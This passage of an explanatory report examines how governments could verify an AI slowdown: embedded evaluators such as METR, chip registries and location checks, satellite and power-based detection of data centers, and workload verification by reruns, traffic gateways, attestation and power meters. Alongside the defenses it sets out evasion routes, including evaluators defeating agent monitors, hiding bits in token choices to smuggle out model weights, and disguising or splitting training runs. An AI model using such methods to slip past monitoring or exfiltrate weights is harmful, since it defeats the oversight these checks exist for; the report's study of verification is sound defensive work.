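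The group considers another approach competitive with publication. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building the findings into its best models. The government could then lower the required amount of safety research if the gains were too large. The auditors would need to know almost as much about frontier training as the company's own staff. But they would be estimating the effect of a whole program, so overestimates for some projects could offset underestimates for others.

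None of these answers makes it safe to exempt a large amount of research based on its label. Keeping the exempt share small at first is a more dependable protection. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5 percent, which it could accept even if companies used all of it for capabilities. A larger allowance, such as the 25 percent the project eventually wants, makes sense only if publication or the auditors' estimates prove to work in practice.

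### What embedded evaluators have seen so far

Someone has to do this checking from inside the company. The closest precedent is the embedded evaluator, and METR has the most experience in that role. Its access was limited at first, but for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week placements, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. An employee of the research group Redwood Research took part in the second. Both times, the visitors tried to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. These findings matter for compute auditors, who would also rely on records from a company's internal systems.

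Anthropic went further on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them. These terms are better than those of an older arrangement, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it requested no redactions.

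The first results under the new terms came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish that about its host shows some independence. But readers could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers.

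Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, which is a reasonable concern. A company that takes this view may well let an auditor see its job log but refuse to publish how its compute is divided. That could be enough for a regulator, since an auditor can confirm that research stayed under 15 percent of compute without releasing the log. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to trust the auditor. METR has been doing a somewhat different job, assessing risk and how much AI speeds up research. Tracing half a million chips every two weeks would take more people, or AI systems to help them. The AI Futures Project points out that AI auditors could read confidential records and then have their memories erased.

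Funding is a harder problem, because an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has an obvious reason not to upset its client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but even it accepts free use of AI companies' models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense.

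California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, so auditors will probably be at work well before the state has certified any. Those auditors will also need good security. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys and probed its systems earlier in 2026, apparently without reaching anything sensitive, and an auditor who held several companies' job logs would be a much more attractive target.

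### Whistleblowers and penalties for false reports

Employees can expose things an auditor would struggle to find in a log. A researcher knows what an experiment was for, even if the log labels it as something else, and a company that moved a large project to a contractor would have to tell the people who use the results. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to verify a compute rule, although it would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

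Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate fraud that involves many people. They are less useful against the gradual mislabeling that Larsen and Dean worry about, because each employee may sincerely believe that a borderline project is safety research. Many employees also own shares in the company and would lose money if it fell behind. If AI agents come to design and run most experiments, a few executives could redirect a lot of research without many people knowing. That is a reason to give auditors the agents' records as well as access to the staff.

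California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers a starting point for liability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes its approach as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check the claims. Larsen and Dean would have companies include the compute disclosure in the safety framework that the law already requires them to publish. But the law's whistleblower protections, as passed in 2025, mainly cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not protect an engineer who schedules chips and notices a mislabeled job. The law also caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, using 30,000 chips costs more than that every day, so the fine would do little to deter a company willing to hide that much research.

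The proposers want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to a place where errors have more serious consequences, such as financial reports or a regulation with heavy penalties. Executives who sign a financial report can be personally liable if they know it is false, and investors can sue. Much of the benefit might come before anyone went to court, because a chief executive and board who had to vouch for the numbers would want their own staff to check them first. Those checks could also uncover a scheme that the leadership knew nothing about.

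## Locating AI chips and undeclared data centers

A company's job log covers only declared compute, meaning the chips that the company has reported to the verifier. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international limits on AI and found that they offered much more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

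### Counting chips from the factory onward

The easiest place to start counting AI chips is the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. With production and sales records from these firms and from chip designers such as Nvidia, a government would know how many chips had entered the market without relying on anyone who might want to hide some. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, and expect that to remain true for some years.

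A registry would then follow each chip after its sale. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global one, along with a chain of custody, meaning a record of every transfer between the factory and the final user. An entry would need at least the chip's serial number, type, owner and address. Between inspections, a national registry would update its total as follows:

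chips now = chips at the last count + new deliveries − exports − chips scrapped.

If the seller and the buyer both have to report a resale, a mismatch between their reports gives inspectors a lead. Scrapping is harder to check because there is no buyer to file a second report. A company with 500,000 chips that reported 5 percent of them broken in a year would remove 25,000 from the registry. If those chips still worked, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, or the manufacturer would have to take them back.

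Chips sold before the registry existed are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. About 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the stock, although it looked only for large sites.

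### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

The owner of a chip may rent it to someone else, so a government also needs to know who the customers are. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and sends a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The company wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code.

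A developer could hide a large training run by splitting it among several cloud companies. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. Divided among ten providers, that is about 7 million hours each, and no provider would see the whole run. To detect it, the providers would have to report to a shared database and find out who controls each customer, since one company could rent chips under ten names.

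The United States has begun to require such checks, but only to keep computing power from China and other rivals. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires overseas data centers to investigate whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo owns or controls their customers. A data center needs a license if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centers already above that limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points on the scale that US export rules normally use, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

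That is strict enough to catch customers much smaller than a frontier developer, but it would not cover an American AI company that secretly rented chips in Virginia. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also would have left out the domestic customers who matter most for a slowdown in the US.

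### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location by answering a message from a server whose position the verifier knows. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second. If the answer arrives *t* seconds after the server sent the message, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometers.

If a signal takes one millisecond to travel from a server to the chip and back, the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables bend, and the chip takes time to respond. Each server's measurement puts the chip inside a circle around that server, so with servers in several places, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

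Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that the method would show which country a chip was in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For that accuracy, the server would have to be close enough to the chip to receive its answer within about 0.2 milliseconds. This is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not reached Beijing, but not to tell apart data centers in northern Virginia, where many stand within a few miles of each other.

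Delaying the signal only makes it look as if the chip could be farther away, which an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues would itself arouse suspicion. A more serious attack would be to copy the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers into another device at the approved address. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. Nvidia's tool depends on signed reports that only its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support, although the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes exist for H100s.

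A chip disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a location check. Many chips would be disconnected for innocent reasons, such as repairs, so inspectors would mainly use a missing response to decide where to visit.

### Finding data centers from the outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide at a large site. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with many towers stands out in satellite images. Infrared images can also show the heat.

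A data center with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. That is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better than this classifier at finding small data centers.

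Electricity records help locate undeclared data centers, but they also point to many other facilities. A data center uses power at a steady rate day and night, as do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. Ansari found no published estimate of how often a search based on power use would flag the wrong building. Sites that generate their own electricity might not show up in utility records, though their fuel deliveries and permits could reveal them.

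A company trying to hide its chips could also, for example, put them inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The US government has some advantages at home that it would not have abroad. It can fly over any building, require records from utilities and interview construction workers.

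### How hard it would be to hide a large training run

Suppose a company wants to do a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in a large run it might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the company needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The site would draw about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. That is well above the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data center.

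The company could make the site smaller by waiting longer or buying better chips. The table assumes that a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and needs 2 kilowatts in total.

| Length of run | H100s | Power with H100s | Newer chips | Power with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 6,400 | 13 MW |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 11 MW | 3,200 | 6 MW |

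With newer chips and a full year, the site needs less than 10 megawatts. Waiting a year would normally put the company behind its rivals, but less so during a slowdown, when they would be moving more slowly too.

A company could also split the training run across several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 H100s each would draw 4.5 megawatts apiece, and satellites might miss all of them. But the sites would have to keep combining their updates to the model. For a model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 400 gigabytes. If the sites had to exchange that every ten seconds, each would need a connection of 320 gigabits per second, which requires dedicated fiber and would attract attention. If one exchange an hour were enough, each would need only about 0.9 gigabits per second, which many offices have. Training with such rare exchanges tends to be less efficient, so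 the company would probably need extra chips. Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to rules based on compute, and notes that software for recognizing training jobs also becomes less accurate when the work is spread across cloud companies.

A training run split across ten sites could well escape satellite detection. It would still need all 32,000 chips, which would cost $800 million at an assumed $25,000 each, and staff to install and run them at each site. Sales records and employees are therefore a better way to catch it than satellites.

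The registry would have to be very accurate, though, because the 32,000 chips are only 0.16 percent of the world's stock. If a global registry omitted 1 percent of chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for six such runs at once. For a domestic slowdown, the government could accept a rougher count of the world's chips if it had a nearly complete count for the few companies able to train a frontier model, including their subsidiaries, cloud suppliers and contractors.

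### Inspecting sites and reducing their number

Inspectors can check the registry against the actual hardware. They don't need to look at every chip. If 5 percent of the chips registered at a site were missing, and inspectors asked to see 100 chosen at random from the registry, the chance of finding at least one gap would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

If 1 percent of the chips were missing, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone, and they would have to ask to see about 300 chips to raise that chance to 95 percent. They could also look for chips that were never registered, follow network cables to neighboring buildings and compare the power entering the site with what the declared chips should use.

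Inspectors have to arrive with little or no warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill in Congress mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give the owner time to move chips out before the auditors arrived. Inspectors also need the right to enter undeclared buildings so that they can check sites that look suspicious in satellite images.

A government could make all of this easier by requiring companies to gather their AI chips into a limited number of monitored data centers. Inspectors could then be there all the time, and could cut the power to a whole site from one point if the company broke the rules. Any large group of AI chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten build their scheme on this idea, though only one of the eight proposals they reviewed includes it. That proposal, a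 draft treaty, would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a group that small, so the treaty would rely on getting the chips into known buildings at the start.

Moving chips is expensive, and universities, hospitals and small firms have good reasons to keep a few of their own. Large shared sites would also be attractive targets for attackers. A domestic slowdown could avoid much of this expense, disruption and risk by applying the requirement only to frontier companies, whose chips are mostly in very large data centers already, and relying on the registry for small owners.

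### How well the United States tracks chips now

The US government has tried for years to keep track of AI chips under export controls, with poor results. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he meant smuggling into China, and that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. It was his first such acknowledgment, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) notes that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and a false statement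 by any of them can make the record of where the chips went unreliable.

Criminal cases give some idea of the scale of smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion in American servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. If all the money had bought servers at $40,000 per chip, it would have paid for about 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the 90-day run needs. The charges are not proof, and nobody knows how many shipments went unnoticed.

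Chips can also serve Chinese developers without being smuggled. At the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where their owners said they were. The November rule tries to address this through its customer checks. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipment.

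Nvidia has also tightened its own requirements. Three days before the hearing, it said cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain what would happen to a customer that refused.

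Congress may soon make location checks mandatory. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

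Scott endorsed the bill and two related measures on the day of the hearing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, Congress had not yet passed that year's defense bill.

The House committee's version applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. If it became law unchanged, the government could know more about an American company's chips in Malaysia than about its chips in Texas. To verify a slowdown at home, the government would have to extend the tracking to chips that stay in the United States.

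## Checking what declared chips are running

A government that knows where a company's chips are still has to find out what they are doing. Suppose a company reports that 30,000 of its chips spent the week answering customers' questions. An auditor could verify this by copying everything on those chips, but the copy would include the company's code, its customers' conversations and the model's weights, so anyone who stole it would have a frontier model. Engineers are therefore looking for ways to let an auditor check such a report while learning little more than whether it is true.

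According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an auditor has to confirm both that each declared job produced the results the company claims and that the declared jobs account for all the time on the chips. Repeating a job can confirm its entry in the company's log, but it won't reveal other jobs the company left out. A power meter can show that chips were busy when the company reported them idle, but it gives only a rough idea of what they were doing.

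### Rerunning a sample of jobs

The auditor picks a job from the log, and the company supplies the model, code, input and output. A separate computer reruns the job and compares the two outputs. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The auditor provides the machines and protects them from tampering, while the company controls what leaves the building. The auditor gets a pass or a fail and never sees the weights.

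A sample is enough, as it was for research projects and registered chips. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of a log's entries are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. That chance hardly depends on the length of the log, so a company with ten million entries needs about as many checks as one with a hundred thousand.

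This only works if the company can't change its entries after it learns which ones the auditor has picked. The false jobs must also be in the log, because the auditor can't draw a job that the company never recorded. The 95 percent figure also assumes that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. If reruns exposed only half of the false entries checked, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one.

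Checking random log entries could also miss a few large false ones. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, and ten false ones account for 6 percent of the company's compute. Checking 300 random entries would have a 3 percent chance of finding any of the ten. The auditor should instead pick random chip-hours and check whichever job was using them. Then *f* is 6 percent, and 300 checks would almost certainly find a false entry.

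Comparing outputs is difficult because chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the type of chip and the number of requests it handles at once. Occasionally this changes a word in the model's answer. An auditor who allows for such differences also gives the company a little room to cheat. Even a perfect match doesn't show why the company ran the job, so the company could label capability research as customer work and still pass the test.

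### Cryptographic records of training

Repeating a months-long training run to check it would cost too much. In a scheme called proof of training, or proof of learning, the company saves a copy of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in each interval. The auditor picks a few intervals, trains from the earlier copy on the same data, and checks whether the result is close to the later copy.

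The company gives the auditor a hash of each copy as soon as the copy is saved, so the auditor can detect later edits. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. The auditor can therefore keep the hashes for years without learning any of the company's secrets.

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the company faked 10 percent of them. Rerunning 45 randomly chosen intervals would catch at least one fake with 99 percent probability, using 4.5 percent of the original run's computing. This assumes the test can detect a fake, which is still an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct weights and data that pass the check without having done the declared training. Ansari notes that nobody has yet developed a protocol that is both efficient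 and provably secure. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would show that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else, but it needs far too much computing for training runs of this size.

With a reliable record of this kind, an auditor could check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs by adding up the FLOP in each interval. The record would not reveal a second run that the company kept secret.

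### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

A secret run is worth less to a company that can't get the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would handle outgoing data in four steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address label where a sender could hide a message. It uses random numbers that the company and the auditor generate together, so neither can choose them.
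2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends the auditor only the hash. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the company a copy of this signal, so the company can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The company has to produce the data behind each one, and a trusted cluster reruns the job to see whether it yields the same data.

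The company and the auditor can each watch the other's equipment through such splitters, so they don't have to agree on a chip that both trust. This helps because a factory could build a chip with a hidden flaw that no inspection would find.

Cankaya and colleagues have estimated the costs but have measured very little. They assume 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token:

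100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second.

The company would have to store a full year of this traffic, 1.26 billion gigabytes, in case the auditor asked for it. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the formatting is repetitive and easy to compress. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far it has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in the example. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed looks achievable, but the complete design still needs testing.

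The hashes could reveal short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the auditor could calculate the hash of every possible token and find the one that matched. Grouping at least ten tokens under each hash would make guessing impractical.

A larger leak comes from the rounding problem. Because a rerun can't reproduce every answer exactly, a company could hide about 0.1 bits in each token through its choice of words. With 200,000 chips, this could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would fix this. Engineers can already do so when the chips, software and grouping of requests are the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does it for a frontier model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

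The gateway has a more basic weakness for verifying a slowdown, because a company may not need to take its results out of the building. It could secretly train a better model and use it there to design the next one. If the company eventually took its findings out, they might fit on a few pages. To catch this, the auditor would need more devices on the cables between chips, or enough reruns to show that the declared jobs left no time for anything else.

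### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can also produce evidence about its own work, which is called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its control software is an approved version. It can then use the key to sign a report that lists the hashes of the model, code and data in a job. An auditor who knows the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

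Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports about the software it is running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has used security features of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic. These features let the institute test a model without seeing its weights, and kept the test questions hidden from Anthropic.

These features were designed to protect cloud customers from one another, not to stop an owner who can physically tamper with the chip. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke the security of an Intel component with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari adds that the H100's version covers jobs on a single chip, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has planned to extend it to several chips.

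The auditor also needs to know that no reports are missing, because a company could run a forbidden job and delete the report. Control software that refused to run any job without filing a report would prevent this, provided the company couldn't replace the software.

### Sealed enclosures and slower links

One way to protect the evidence is to seal the chip in a case with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out, counts the operations and signs the record. If somebody opened the case, the second processor would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. Its designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. They are confident that some version is feasible, but strong physical security "could take several years", and nobody has worked out how much the second processor would slow the chip.

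Ansari argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. A government laboratory could probably open and alter one chip without leaving obvious damage, but would struggle to do so with thousands. Inspectors who examine a random sample therefore have a good chance of catching large-scale tampering. They would have more trouble detecting a flaw built into every chip at the factory.

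Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult by allowing fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates about once a second, while a small group can serve customers on its own. One proposal would limit connections between groups to 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, one 400-gigabyte exchange for a model with 200 billion weights would take almost seven minutes.

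The company's code and data would stay private because inspectors would look only at cables and switches. But newer training methods could make the limits less effective, because they need far fewer exchanges. Ansari cites a run called INTELLECT-1 that combined its updates once every 38 minutes, leaving ample time for a seven-minute transfer. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on whether such limits can block training without impeding inference.

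### What a power meter can show

An auditor can measure a chip's power use by clamping a meter onto its power cable, without having to trust the chip. Training produces a recognizable pattern because the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange updates. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Under three of the disguises, their improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training without prior examples of the disguise being tested. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached a similar accuracy using readings that the chip already reports, but accuracy fell to 43 percent against the most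 effective disguise.

A detector that learns what training looks like can miss training disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that instead uses a recording of the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was working for only half an hour of that time. The method's weak point is that the recording may include undeclared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the part of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the hardest case completely and gave no sign of a fault. The experiment also used only one chip and a very small model.

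Meters for a whole building would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. The only disguise that defeated the method was making the amount of work vary enormously between training steps. In small tests, training that way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to get equally good results. Cheating might not be worth that much extra compute, if real data centers behave like the simulated one.

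Power is a poor guide to the amount of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the chip's settings and the numbers it is multiplying. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out the most that a company could hide:

hidden operations = energy the auditor can't account for / lowest energy per operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work could reach 116 percent of the machine's capacity at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. When the auditor could rerun the declared jobs and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent, close to the 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean hope auditors can achieve.

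### Why training is getting harder to recognize

Much of frontier models' training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and takes a large fraction of the computing.

A developer could exploit this. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a company that uses 95 percent of its compute to generate attempts under inspection, and the other 5 percent to calculate the new weights in undeclared data centers. If the company had 500,000 chips, 25,000 would be hidden. An auditor would correctly find that every declared chip was running inference, while training continued at nearly its usual efficiency.

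But the company would have to keep sending new weights back to the declared chips, and slow links would delay this. A traffic gateway would also record the attempts going out and the weights coming in, so the auditor could ask where the new model came from. Knowing which model a chip is running and where its output goes is therefore more useful than knowing only that it is doing inference.

Even an accurate inference label wouldn't show whether a company is complying with a cap on research compute, because meters can't distinguish agents doing research from agents serving customers. A deployment lag is easier to check because it depends on which model the company uses. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds monitoring hardware, gives the example of a company proving that its internal research runs on a specific model that has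 passed certain tests. Rerunning a sample of the agents' work would help confirm this, since a different model would give different answers.

### Cooperative companies and distrustful rivals

Ansari rates these methods by how close they are to use. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs research" methods are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Method | Readiness, as rated in April 2026 |
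|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Recognizing training from power and other signals | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it cheats |
| Signed chip reports | Near-term with commercial features; needs research to cover large runs or resist a hostile state |
| Proof of training | Needs research |
| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | Needs research |
| Limits on links | Near-term with external equipment; speculative if built into chips |

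Traffic fingerprinting isn't on Ansari's list. It would count as near-term because its parts are already in commercial use, but the complete system has run only in simulation. Anything that requires new chips is much further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and another 4 years to get enough of them into use. The work also depends on a small group of engineers, described in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

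The US government could start checking with existing chips if the companies cooperated. Auditors could take hashes of the job log as the company writes it, rerun a few hundred jobs every two weeks on company machines that the auditors control, and install power meters. To cheat, a company would mostly have to use software, by altering a chip's control program or disguising its jobs, and trust its engineers to keep quiet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a large training run, but less so for thousands of mislabeled experiments.

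A rival government would have to assume that the company's own government was helping it cheat and that its engineers were loyal. China would have reason to suspect hidden functions in chips that an American company designed, and each side would worry that the other's monitoring devices were spying on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides publish the designs of all such devices, watch their manufacture and take random samples apart. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical checks.

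Until then, two governments that distrust each other would have to rely on switching chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power wherever other checks gave no assurance, and have inspectors keep confirming that it stayed off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers, and that better verification tools would allow them to reopen.

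## Better algorithms and limits on research

Most of the checks described so far involve counting or monitoring chips. They can slow AI development only as long as a given capability takes a lot of chips, and better training methods and data reduce the number needed every year.

### Effective compute

Researchers describe this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

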